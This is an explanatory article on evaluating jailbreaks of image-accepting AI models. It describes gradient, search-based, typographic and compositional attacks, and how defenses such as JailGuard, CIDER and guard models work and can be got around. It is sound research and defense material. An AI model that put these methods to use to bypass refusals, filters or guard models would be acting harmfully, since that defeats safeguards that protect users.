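# Combining attacks and reporting the worst case in multimodal jailbreak evaluations

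## What a multimodal jailbreak evaluation does

A multimodal jailbreak evaluation tests whether an attacker can get harmful help out of an AI model that accepts images as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud or with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the help anyway. The evaluator starts from a fixed list of harmful requests, attacks the model with each one and reports the share of requests for which the attack succeeded. Low figures appear in papers and model documentation as evidence that a model is safe or a defense works, so the choice of attacks matters a good deal.

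### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it converts into vectors (lists of numbers). Images must also be converted into vectors before the model can process them. According to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making vision-language models more efficient to run, most current models of this kind have three components. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a projector converts those features into vectors that fit the language model. The language model then processes the image and text vectors together and writes its answer token by token.

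Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a small example. The software resizes an image so that it divides into 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder processes the patches, and a pooling step merges each block of nine into one vector, so the language model receives eight vectors. At the highest resolution setting, an image can produce up to 1,120 vectors.

Models process images in different ways. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and passes raw image patches through a single matrix multiplication. In the open models that *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes, a tokenizer replaces each small region of the image with an entry from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes, and a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens. When a model represents images as continuous vectors, small changes to the pixels shift the vectors slightly, so an attacker with access to the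 model's gradients can adjust an image step by step. A fixed vocabulary interrupts the gradient calculation, but *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids this problem by using a smooth substitute for the tokenizer.

### Why refusals may not carry over to images

Many of these models begin as text models. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers joined an existing language model to an existing vision encoder. They first trained only the projector between them, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together. Safety training is also commonly strongest for text, as Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) observe in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. An attacker can therefore put a harmful request in a picture, where refusal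 training is often weaker.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured the two routes separately. They tested ten recent open models on 472 harmful requests, varying the text and the image independently. When the text stated the harmful request, most models refused about as often with a harmful picture as with a blank one or none. Results varied more when the text was a neutral template asking for the steps of whatever activity the picture showed. Refusal rates then ranged from 10% to 93% across models for pictures of harmful scenes. The range was 62% to 100% for pictures with the harmful request written in them, presumably because the models read the words and reacted to them as text.

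The same team looked for the cause inside the models and found a small set of neurons, 88 per model on average, whose activity drives the refusal of harmful text. Disabling them cut refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. The same search on harmful images found between zero and nine neurons per model, and disabling those changed the refusal rate by about one percentage point. This is fairly direct evidence that refusal in these models depends mainly on the text. The evidence is limited because the team chose requests that models nearly always refuse in text form and used a single language model to score the answers.

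Attacks on commercial models gave similar results. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested image attacks on six frontier models and built text-only equivalents for comparison. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, one attack succeeded on 40.9% of requests as an image and 10.7% as text. *Text2VLM* (2025) moved parts of text-only test sets into images and found that refusal rates fell considerably, except on sets where the models had rarely refused the text versions.

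The size of the gap in any given model is harder to predict, so an evaluator has to measure it for the system being tested. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) cites earlier findings that even a blank or irrelevant image can weaken refusals, and reports that models whose image and text vectors lie further apart tend to be less safe. But Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the smallest of the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, refused harmful text more often when any image came with it.

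### One evaluation from start to end

The usual procedure follows *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a test set and evaluation pipeline that many later studies reuse. It begins with a behavior, a harmful request that stays the same while the attacks vary. For example, the behavior might be a request for a message that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords.

An attack turns this behavior into a test case, an input the system can receive, which here consists of an image and a text. One kind of attack might write the request into the picture and pair it with a harmless-looking question. Another might leave the request in the text and add computed noise to an unrelated photograph. In 110 of HarmBench's 510 behaviors, the request itself already includes an image, such as a photograph of a lock with a question about how to get past it. For these behaviors, the evaluator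 needs to record which part of the picture belongs to the behavior and which part the attack added.

The evaluation sends the test case to the system under test, which is the model plus any defense around it. The system returns a refusal, an answer, or a notice that a filter has blocked the exchange. A judge, which may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model, compares this response with the behavior and decides whether the response counts as harmful help. In the example, the judge would count a general warning about phishing as a failed attack and a usable message as a successful one.

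The evaluator repeats this for every behavior and computes the attack success rate (ASR), the share of behaviors for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. With n behaviors b₁ to bₙ, responses r₁ to rₙ, and a judge c that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

ASR = (1/n) × [c(r₁, b₁) + c(r₂, b₂) + … + c(rₙ, bₙ)]

Papers do not all calculate ASR the same way. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single behavior as the percentage of test cases that work. If an attack produces five test cases for the password request and one succeeds, the ASR is 20%. Azulay and colleagues also allow five attempts but count the behavior as broken if any attempt succeeds, so the same result would give 100%. Seemingly minor settings can also affect ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted response length could change it by up to 30% under the simple word-matching judges of earlier work, and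 they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

Later benchmarks follow the same steps in the same order but include more options at each one. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), built for multimodal models, has 13 attacks and 15 defenses.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Every result depends on a threat model, which is the evaluator's assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. The attacker's access to the system makes the largest difference. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the interface returns the probabilities of possible next tokens or only the finished text. An attacker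 can use the probabilities to see whether a failed attempt came close.

Multimodal systems add an intermediate level of access. Their developers often reuse a public vision encoder, so an attacker may have access to that component but know nothing else about the system. Jain and colleagues call this gray-box access. Of the 65 studies whose set-ups they tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 a mixture.

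An attacker can use gradient methods without access to the target model's internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the input on a model that is open to inspection and then uses it on the target. Jain and colleagues describe how images computed on open vision encoders made Google's Bard chatbot misdescribe their contents. This was an error of perception rather than a jailbreak, but the transfer worked on the same principle.

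Attacks also differ in how closely they are tailored to the defense. A static attack is an input prepared in advance, without feedback from the system under test, such as an image from a set stored for an earlier paper. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense. Static sets are popular because they take few resources and are easy to repeat. They become less useful after publication, however, because developers of new defenses know what the sets contain and can train against them.

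### Where a defense can sit

Some defenses act on the input before it reaches the model. A guard model, a separate model that labels content as safe or unsafe, can screen the image and text, or a filter can alter the image to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Other defenses change how the model itself behaves, through safety training, adversarial training (training on attack inputs) or instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's. A guard model can also check the model's response and block it if it is harmful.

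Liu and colleagues divide the middle position into encoder and generator, because an attacker who has only the vision encoder can attack it without using the generator. They also separate defenses that classify inputs or outputs from defenses that change what the model generates. An attacker has to get a harmful input or output past a classifier, but has to steer a changed model back into giving the answer.

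A filter's position affects what an image attack has to achieve. A filter that reads only the user's text may miss a harmful request if the harmful part is in the image, while an output filter checks the model's answer, which is plain text however the request was made. Azulay and colleagues found that ordinary text classifiers on the output side caught many of the harmful responses their image attacks produced. But Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbroken model can give its answer in an encoded form that the filter does not recognize. They recommend combining filters with defenses built into the model.

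An ASR therefore applies only to the exact system that the evaluator tested. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4's safety without filters to measure the model's own behavior, and reported few policy violations. That choice is sensible because anyone can download the model and run it without filters. But readers can infer little from the results about a product that adds guard models to Gemma 4's input and output, and a test of that product would be equally weak evidence about the model alone.

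### A failed attack and a robust system

Calling a system robust means claiming that it resists every attack the threat model allows, so one successful attack refutes the claim. A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work with these settings and this much effort. The invented results below are for ten behaviors and two attacks on the same system.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
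|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| Attack B | broken | broken | – | broken | broken | – | broken | – | broken | – | 60% |

An evaluator who ran only attack A would correctly report an ASR of 0%, but that result would not show that the system resists attacks in general. Running A on a thousand behaviors instead of ten would measure A's success rate more precisely but give no information about B. Averaging the two attacks gives 30%, which understates what an attacker who can choose B will achieve. Even the 60% is a minimum, because a third attack might elicit behaviors 3, 6, 8 and 10, which neither A nor B elicited.

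Images add another reason for caution, because an attack can fail when the model does not understand the picture. Azulay and colleagues had their judges record misunderstandings separately from refusals, and in early trials they often saw models describe an image literally or go off topic. *Text2VLM* notes that open models still read text in pictures less well than the leading closed ones. If a low ASR comes from poor reading, it is likely to rise when the next version of the model reads better, even if nobody has weakened its safety training.

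The table is invented, but the pattern is common in practice. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published defenses for language models, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of them. These were text defenses, so the numbers do not carry over directly to images. The original tests relied on static attacks or on generic ones with little computation behind them, and that flaw does carry over. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defense cannot count as robust if it fails against any adaptive attack of the kinds they describe.

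Evaluators can't run every attack that a threat model allows, but they can run an attack portfolio, a set of attacks that work in different ways, on the same behaviors and the same system. Each attack needs a stated query budget (how many times it may call the system) and a stated compute budget for the attacker's own calculations, because an attack that stops early can make almost any defense look good. To combine the results, evaluators count a behavior as broken if at least one attack breaks it. The report must list the attacks, access levels, budgets and judge alongside the combined figure so that readers can see which attackers the result covers.

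## Four families of attack and what each needs

Similar attacks tend to fail in the same way, so a portfolio needs attacks of different kinds. Most published image jailbreaks fall into four families. Gradient attacks adjust an image's pixels by calculating how each change affects the model's output. Search-based attacks try an input, score the response and use the score to choose what to keep or try next. Typographic attacks draw the request as text inside the image. Compositional attacks split or disguise the request so that neither the image nor the text looks harmful alone. Several well-known attacks belong to two families.

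### Gradient attacks

A gradient attack needs a starting image, a model whose weights the attacker can read, and some text that the attacker wants the model to write. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, described a simple version that later papers call Visual-Adv. They collected 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ to yₘ, and searched for the image x that made the model most likely to write them:

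minimize over x: −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x) + … + log p(yₘ | x)], subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes sentence y after seeing image x, and x₀ is the starting image. The condition on the right is the perturbation limit, which keeps every color value of every pixel within ε of its starting value. A small ε keeps the picture looking like the original. An attacker who does not care what the picture looks like can start from random noise and drop the limit. Qi and colleagues ran both versions.

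The usual method is projected gradient descent, which changes the image and leaves the model's weights fixed. At each step, the attack computes the gradient, which is how the sum would change with each pixel. It then moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the sum and pulls back any that have gone past the limit. The gradient is much more informative than a refusal because it gives a direction for every pixel even while the model still refuses.

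The optimization in Visual-Adv includes no harmful request. The finished image still made models comply with many requests unrelated to the 66 sentences, including one for murder instructions. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by adjusting its input rather than its weights. An image that works for many requests is called universal, and an evaluator can reuse it across a whole test set.

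Images suit this method better than text does. In MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, a small image occupies 32 tokens, and Qi and colleagues calculate that it can have about 10^362,507 values. Thirty-two words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations. An attack can also adjust pixel values almost continuously, whereas in text it has to replace whole tokens.

*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) changed the target text. Its attack, ImgJP, pairs each harmful request q with an answer a that opens by agreeing to help, then optimizes an image x to maximize the sum of log p(a | q, x) over the pairs. The idea is that a model that has started to agree will usually go on to comply. ImgJP puts no limit on the image. A variant, DeltaJP, looks for a single small perturbation that works when the attacker adds it to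 many different images.

An attack can meet either objective without getting useful harmful help from the model. In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) found that Visual-Adv images made MiniGPT-4 write toxic text that did not follow the request. Images optimized for agreement sometimes produced a promise to help followed by harmless advice. Their own attack, the Universal Master Key (UMK), first optimizes an image toward harmful sentences, then optimizes the image and a short text suffix together toward agreeing answers. To update the suffix, the attack uses the gradient only to choose candidate token replacements, then tries them and keeps the best one.

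On 100 requests not used in the optimization, UMK succeeded 96% of the time against MiniGPT-4. An image optimized for agreement alone reached 83%, and Visual-Adv reached 64%. The researchers judged the answers by hand, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than one based on refusal phrases. But MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it gave harmful answers to 37% of the requests with no attack.

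*JPS* (Chen, Cui et al., 2025) uses the image and the text for different purposes. It takes gradient steps within a pixel limit to produce an image that gets past the refusal. Language models then improve the accompanying text: one scores the target's answers for relevance and harmfulness, another summarizes their common faults, and a third rewrites the text. The attack alternates between the two parts for several rounds. Because it combines gradient steps on the image with a search over the text, JPS belongs to two families and needs both the target's gradients and a judge.

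A gradient attack mainly requires the attacker's own computing power. The attacker has to hold the whole model in memory and backpropagate through it at every step, but doesn't need to call a commercial service. The attack fails when the gradients are unavailable or misleading. It also tends to fail when the attacker computes the image on one model and uses it on another.

### Why optimized images rarely transfer

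A gradient attack on a closed commercial model has to rely on transfer from an open model, called the surrogate. Niu and colleagues optimized one image against the sum of three surrogates' objectives and reported success rates of 59% on two other open models and 33% and 28% on two more.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, got a very different result in a much larger test of more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Their images always jailbroke the models they were optimized against but had little or no effect on any others. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the surrogate did not make the images transfer, and neither did optimizing against eight models at once.

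The same team then looked for conditions that might make transfer easier. They tested models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image computed on one of these models, the surrogate, raised the rating for harmful and useful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate itself. Further training of a single model gradually removed the effect. Transfer became strong only when the researchers attacked eight models closely related to the target together, and even that failed on a related model whose projector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

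Their tentative explanation is that an image can take so many values (roughly 10^2,000,000 in this study) that the optimization could easily find one that exploited the peculiarities of every surrogate. Breaking eight models together took about as many steps as breaking one, which fits this explanation.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined why their results differed from those of Niu and colleagues. Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it did not open with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense could count. They also did not report success rates for the same requests without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published example requests to LLaVA, one of the target models, without an image, they got almost the same harmful answer. The reported success rate for LLaVA was also close to what they saw from their own models without an attack. The original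 transfer figures are therefore weak evidence that the images had any effect. However, Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images are impossible.

Newer work has found better attacks. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, an attack that constrains how the image is optimized. At each step it shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random, so only patterns that survive those changes help. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels removes fine noise. The attack also rewards output close in meaning to the target answer, whereas earlier attacks were optimized to produce its exact words.

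Constraining the image lowered UltraBreak's success rate on its surrogate from 90% to 82% of requests, but raised its average on four other open models from 52% to 72%. The constrained images also contained shapes resembling letters, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the text-reading training that most of these models share. If they are right, a gradient attack that transfers well may be turning into something like a typographic attack.

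UltraBreak transferred less well to commercial models. Against three small ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), its average success rate was 32%, compared with 20% for the requests without an attack. The test excluded the most harmful requests.

Some of UltraBreak's effect also comes from wording it adds to the request. On one set of requests, this wording alone raised the success rate on a version of LLaVA from 21% to 91%, and the image added only two more points. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the wording alone reached 10% and the full attack reached 72%, so most of the effect there came from adding the image. The main comparison on commercial models does not separate the two effects.

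A transferred image can even make a model less likely to give harmful help. In the same study, UMK succeeded on 98% of requests on its surrogate but averaged 20% on five other models. Without an attack, those five models answered 41% of the same requests. An evaluator who tested a closed model only with transferred images could therefore report a lower figure than plain requests would give, so the evaluation should include plain requests too. A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence of what an attacker with access to the weights could do.

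### Search-based attacks

A search-based attack uses trial and error instead of gradients. It sends an input to the target, scores the answer, and uses the score to select or write the next input. The attacker needs only black-box access, but must be able to query the target repeatedly.

*IDEATOR* (2024) uses one vision-language model to attack another. The attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a text prompt for the target and a description of a picture, which an image generator draws. The target answers the picture and text with no memory of earlier attempts. The attacker model reads the answer, writes a short analysis of what went wrong and revises both parts. The attack starts several of these sequences independently so that it does not use all its attempts on one unpromising idea.

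Against MiniGPT-4 this reached a 94% success rate, the same as UMK in the same comparison, though UMK had full access to the weights. The finished pictures and texts also worked on three other models, succeeding on 75% to 88% of requests, compared with 7% to 16% for plain requests. They probably transferred because they consist of ordinary pictures and readable text, which any capable model can interpret. However, these were all fairly old open models.

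The attack requires an attacker model that doesn't refuse to write jailbreak prompts and can write effective ones. *IDEATOR* used MiniGPT-4 partly because its language model is permissive, while some better-aligned models often resist writing such prompts. If the attacker model refuses or produces weak attacks, the success rate against the target will look low for reasons unrelated to the target. Evaluators should record those failures separately.

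SI-Attack, from *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025), proposes inputs much more simply, by shuffling the words of the request and rearranging blocks of the image. A judge model scores each answer, and the attack stops when the score is high enough or it reaches the attempt limit. It then returns the highest-scoring version of the input. Each shuffle starts from the original input, and earlier answers do not guide later proposals as they do in *IDEATOR*, so SI-Attack is similar to repeated random sampling.

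Shuffling works because models can often process a scrambled request correctly without detecting that they should refuse it. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, shuffling the text raised the average score from 2.48 to 3.32 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 1.65 to 3.38 for InternVL-2. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because Zhao and colleagues kept the highest score from three shuffles. Other alterations they tried, such as deleting words and blurring pictures, raised the scores less. They suggest that some alterations destroy too much of the meaning and others leave the request easy to recognize. SI-Attack can also fail for either reason.

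JOOD also fits best here. According to Jain and colleagues, it transforms a harmful input to look unlike the data used in safety training, which makes the model less certain that the input is malicious. *OmniSafeBench-MM* groups it with SI-Attack for this reason. JOOD does not need gradients or a request split between image and text. It is a search if the evaluator tries several transformations and keeps whichever one works, and a static attack if the evaluator prepares a single transformed image in advance.

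Search can also extend over a conversation. The attack in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three inputs at each turn: a text alone, the same text with a generated picture, and a reworded text that relies on the picture. If none succeeds, the attack keeps the answer closest in meaning to the original request. It then moves to the next turn, retries the current one or goes back to an earlier one. The attack needs an interface that lets the attacker continue a conversation and discard parts of it.

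All these attacks need calls to the target, and most also need calls to an attacker model, an image generator or a judge. They fail when the call budget runs out too early, when the proposals are too similar, or when the score is misleading. If the judge scores empty answers as harmful, for example, the search will move toward empty answers.

### Typographic attacks

Typographic attacks rely on vision-language models' ability to read text in images. The attacker puts the harmful words in an image instead of the text prompt, then uses the prompt to tell the model to act on them. The basic form uses no feedback from the model, so the attacker can prepare one image per request and send the same set to any model that accepts images.

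FigStep is the standard example. Cui and colleagues describe its images as incomplete lists rendered as text, paired with a text prompt to complete them. The harmful subject appears only in the image. Filling in missing list items is an ordinary task that doesn't resemble a direct request for harmful help.

MM-SafetyBench is a test set, but its images also serve as an attack. For each request, an image generator draws a related scene, and the finished picture combines that scene with the request's key words written as text. The accompanying prompt refers to the picture and omits the harmful words. Later papers call this attack query-relevant images, or QR-Attack.

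The scenes themselves may contribute less than their name suggests. *Dressed in Authority* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) regenerated the MM-SafetyBench scenes with a stronger image generator, but GPT-4.1 still judged the intended harmful meaning ambiguous in about 70% of them. For instance, a picture meant to show someone breaking into a database could be mistaken for one of someone archiving documents. The paper was presenting a competing dataset and relied on one model's judgment, but the finding is plausible. When the scene is unclear, the written words have to convey the request.

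Choi and colleagues found that openly malicious pictures made well-aligned models more cautious, so adding a picture to a text attack sometimes made the attack less effective. Their method therefore keeps a text-only option at every turn.

HADES combines typographic images with methods from two other families. *OmniSafeBench-MM* lists it among attacks that put readable content in a picture, Zhao and colleagues describe how it repeatedly refines prompts, and Schaeffer and colleagues count it among attacks that compute images from gradients. Running all of HADES therefore requires more than black-box access. An evaluator who leaves out the gradient step because the target is closed should report the omission, since the result covers only part of the attack.

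A typographic attack fails if the model cannot read the picture, or if it reads the words and refuses them as it would ordinary text. A filter that extracts text from images can also catch it. FigStep's effect varied widely between the open models Cui and colleagues tested. It raised the success rate on GLM-4.1V from 46% to 88% but lowered it on LLaVA-v1.6 from 80% to 48%, probably because LLaVA-v1.6 rarely refused the plain requests and putting them in an image only made them harder to follow. Because the pictures are fixed, the attack also has the weaknesses of any static attack.

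### Compositional attacks

A compositional attack is meant to split a harmful request between the image and the text so that neither is harmful on its own. The model combines the two parts when it processes them together. In the earlier phishing example, the text might ask for a persuasive note while the image supplies its target and purpose. A guard model that checks the text and image separately may accept both.

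Jailbreak in Pieces, by Shayegani and colleagues (2023), does this with a computed image. Jain and colleagues describe how the attack pairs a generic text with an adversarial image that steers the model's internal representation toward harmful content. The image can look harmless to a person while its vectors resemble those of something dangerous. The attacker needs gradients from the vision encoder but no access to the language model, so the attack is gray-box when the target uses a public encoder. It is also a gradient attack, although it aims at a representation rather than a particular answer. If the developer replaces or retrains the encoder, the image may stop working.

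HIMRD needs no gradients. According to *OmniSafeBench-MM*, it uses heuristic rules to split a harmful request between image and text, then repeatedly revises the input based on the model's answers. This makes it a compositional attack with an added search. An evaluator who only reuses the final inputs from one target on other models leaves out the step that adapts the attack to each model.

Multi-Modal Linkage (MML) hides the request by transforming it. Choi and colleagues give the example of a mirrored image with text explaining how to recover the content. The harmful words are never openly visible, so a filter looking for them may find nothing. The target model must undo the transformation and still follow the rest of the instructions. This can make a more capable model easier to attack, while a weaker model returns a confused answer that looks like a safe one.

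CS-DJ splits the harmful request into parts and surrounds them with other visual material to distract the model. Jain and colleagues explain that this spreads the model's attention and weakens its ability to recognize and stop a harmful answer. The distraction can also make the model lose track of the request.

Most compositional attacks need only black-box access, and the fixed versions need no feedback. Most of the effort goes into preparation, because a person or model has to decide how to divide each request. The target model refuses if the division hides too little, and gives a harmless answer to a different question if it hides too much. To notice the second failure, a judge has to compare the answer with the original behavior.

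### How published taxonomies differ

Researchers do not agree on how to classify these attacks, so the same attack can appear under quite different headings. *OmniSafeBench-MM* divides them first by access, into white-box and black-box attacks, and then by technique. Jain and colleagues sort them by the attacker's goal.

| Attack | *OmniSafeBench-MM* | Jain and colleagues | Another classification |
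|---|---|---|---|
| UMK | Cross-modal white-box | Universal trigger | Cui and colleagues: gradient-based |
| HADES | Structured visual carrier | Multimodal composite | Schaeffer and colleagues: gradient-based |
| JOOD | Out-of-distribution | Universal trigger | Cui and colleagues: manually designed, not universal |
| MML | Hidden risk | Multimodal composite | Choi and colleagues: structure-based |
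| CS-DJ | Out-of-distribution | Multimodal composite | – |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | Not among its 13 attacks | Integrity attack | Schaeffer and colleagues: gradient-based |

Jain et al. and Cui et al. directly contradict each other on whether JOOD is universal. Jain et al. seem to use "universal" to mean that the same kind of transformation works for many requests, while Cui et al. reserve the word for a single image that works for many requests.

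"One attack from each category" can describe very different tests, depending on how attacks are categorized. Choi and colleagues divide single-turn image attacks into those that perturb pixels and those that build a structured input. A portfolio of Visual-Adv and FigStep would cover both classes but include no attack that reacts to the target's answers. Chen and colleagues sort attacks by whether they use text, images or both, which puts Visual-Adv and FigStep in the same class although they need different access and fail for different reasons.

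The access and feedback each attack needs, and the ways it is likely to fail, are more useful for planning a portfolio of attacks. Attacks that combine families, such as JPS and HADES, need everything their parts need.

| Family | Access | Feedback | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | White-box for the full model, gray-box for a shared encoder, or a surrogate for transfer | Gradient for every pixel at each step | Gradients are unavailable or misleading, or the image works only on the surrogate |
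| Search-based | Black-box with repeated queries | Scores or full answers from the target | The budget runs out, the proposals lack variety, the attacker model refuses or the judge is wrong |
| Typographic | Black-box | Usually none | The model misreads the words or recognizes and refuses them, or an image filter detects them |
| Compositional | Usually black-box, but gray-box for Jailbreak in Pieces | None in fixed versions, answers from the target in adaptive ones | The model cannot recombine the parts or loses the original request, or it recognizes the harm once they are combined |

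## Defenses that stop gradients without stopping attacks

A gradient attack works backward from the model's answer to the pixels of the image. When the system includes a defense, the calculation has to pass through the defense too. Suppose the defense turns the image x into D(x) before it reaches the model, and the attacker wants to lower a loss L. In simplified form, the chain rule gives:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂D × ∂D/∂x

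The last factor is how much the defense's output changes when the pixels change. If this factor is zero, undefined or mostly noise, the attacker learns nothing from the product, even when many harmful images would still bypass the defense. An evaluation that uses only gradient attacks will then report a low ASR for a weak defense.

### Steps with no useful gradient

Many multimodal defenses contain a step like this, usually for ordinary engineering reasons. The simplest is a block-or-allow decision. If a filter blocks every input that scores above 0.5, scores of 0.1 and 0.4 lead to the same decision, so the gradient of the decision is zero. The score itself may still have a useful gradient.

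Some defenses change the image at random, for example by cropping or rotating it. A gradient computed for one random version can point in the wrong direction for the next. Other defenses use diffusion denoising, which adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise by running a neural network many times in a row. Gradients computed through that many steps can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large.

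A captioning step replaces the image with a written description and queries the model again with text alone. Captions consist of whole words, so a small change to the pixels either leaves the caption unchanged or swaps one word for another. Some models represent images as discrete tokens, which has the same effect, although this is part of the model's design and not a defense.

### How the main defenses work

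Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, start from the observation that attacks break more easily than ordinary requests when the input changes slightly. Their detector makes several altered copies of the input. For images, the changes include flips, rotations, blurring and masking. The detector sends every copy to the model, converts the N answers into vectors and measures how similar they are. The similarities between answer i and all the answers, scaled to add up to 1, form a distribution Qᵢ. The difference between answers i and j is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

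Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log[Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)]

JailGuard treats an input as an attack if any two answers differ by more than a threshold (0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4) or if every answer is a refusal. The random changes to the input, the written answers and the threshold all interrupt the gradient.

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIDER, which uses denoising to detect attacks. The paper found that an optimized image tends to be closer in meaning to a harmful request than an ordinary picture is, and that denoising reduces this similarity. CIDER runs 350 denoising iterations and compares the image with the request every 50. If the similarity has dropped by more than a set threshold at any of these points, the system refuses. Otherwise the model receives the original image. An attacker therefore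 needs an image whose similarity to the request stays steady during denoising, but the denoised image doesn't have to work as an attack.

ECSO, introduced in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen et al., 2024), uses the model to check its own answers. The model first answers as usual, then a second prompt has it classify that answer as harmful or harmless. The user receives the answer if it is classified as harmless. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the image, guided by the user's request, and answers again from the caption and the request alone. Replacing the image with a caption is meant to restore the refusals that the language model learned from text. An attack can succeed if a harmful first answer passes the self-check or if the caption leads to a harmful second answer.

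AdaShield is a simpler defense that puts a written instruction before the request, telling the model to check the image and text for harmful content and refuse if it finds any. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers one version with a fixed instruction and another that retrieves the most suitable instruction from a pool prepared in advance. A fixed instruction does not mask gradients, because the attacker can run the optimization with the instruction in place. AdaShield targets typographic attacks and similar ones that put harmful content openly in the picture, so *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defenses, tested it only on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES.

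Guard models classify a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), Chi, Karn and colleagues describe a guard that Meta made by fine-tuning a vision-language model. It receives a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, then writes "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories that apply. The verdict is binary, but the guard also assigns a probability to the word "safe", and anyone with the weights can compute the gradient of that probability. Chi and colleagues used this gradient to make small changes to the image, which raised the guard's miss rate on harmful requests from 21% to 70%. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) instead perturbs images to make guard models block harmless requests.

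### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A defense causes gradient masking if it deprives the attacker of useful gradients while harmful inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how to recognize and get around such defenses in image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label. Of nine defenses from one 2018 conference that claimed to resist white-box attacks, seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that each defense's own paper had set.

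"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three types of gradients that hinder attacks. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step, such as a threshold, caption or image tokenizer, is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness, as when JailGuard makes randomly altered copies of an input. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as diffusion denoising.

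An evaluator can look for five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on how far it may change the image still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

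Each of these would be odd if the gradient attack were working. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a worse result from the white-box attack suggests that it is getting stuck. But a defense that shows none of the five signs may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

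The signs of gradient masking can also mislead in multimodal systems, where the attacker may control only part of the input. When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the model's answers, it missed 6% of harmful ones without an attack. An attack on the image raised this to 27%, and doubling the perturbation limit from about half the color range to all of it made no difference. That would suggest masking in an image classifier, but this guard also received the harmful answer as text, which the image attack couldn't change, and may have been relying on it. Chi and colleagues interpret the result this way, and their text attacks support that interpretation. In conversations without images, an optimized suffix on the user's request raised the miss rate for answers from 16% to 30%, while a suffix on the answer raised it to 75%.

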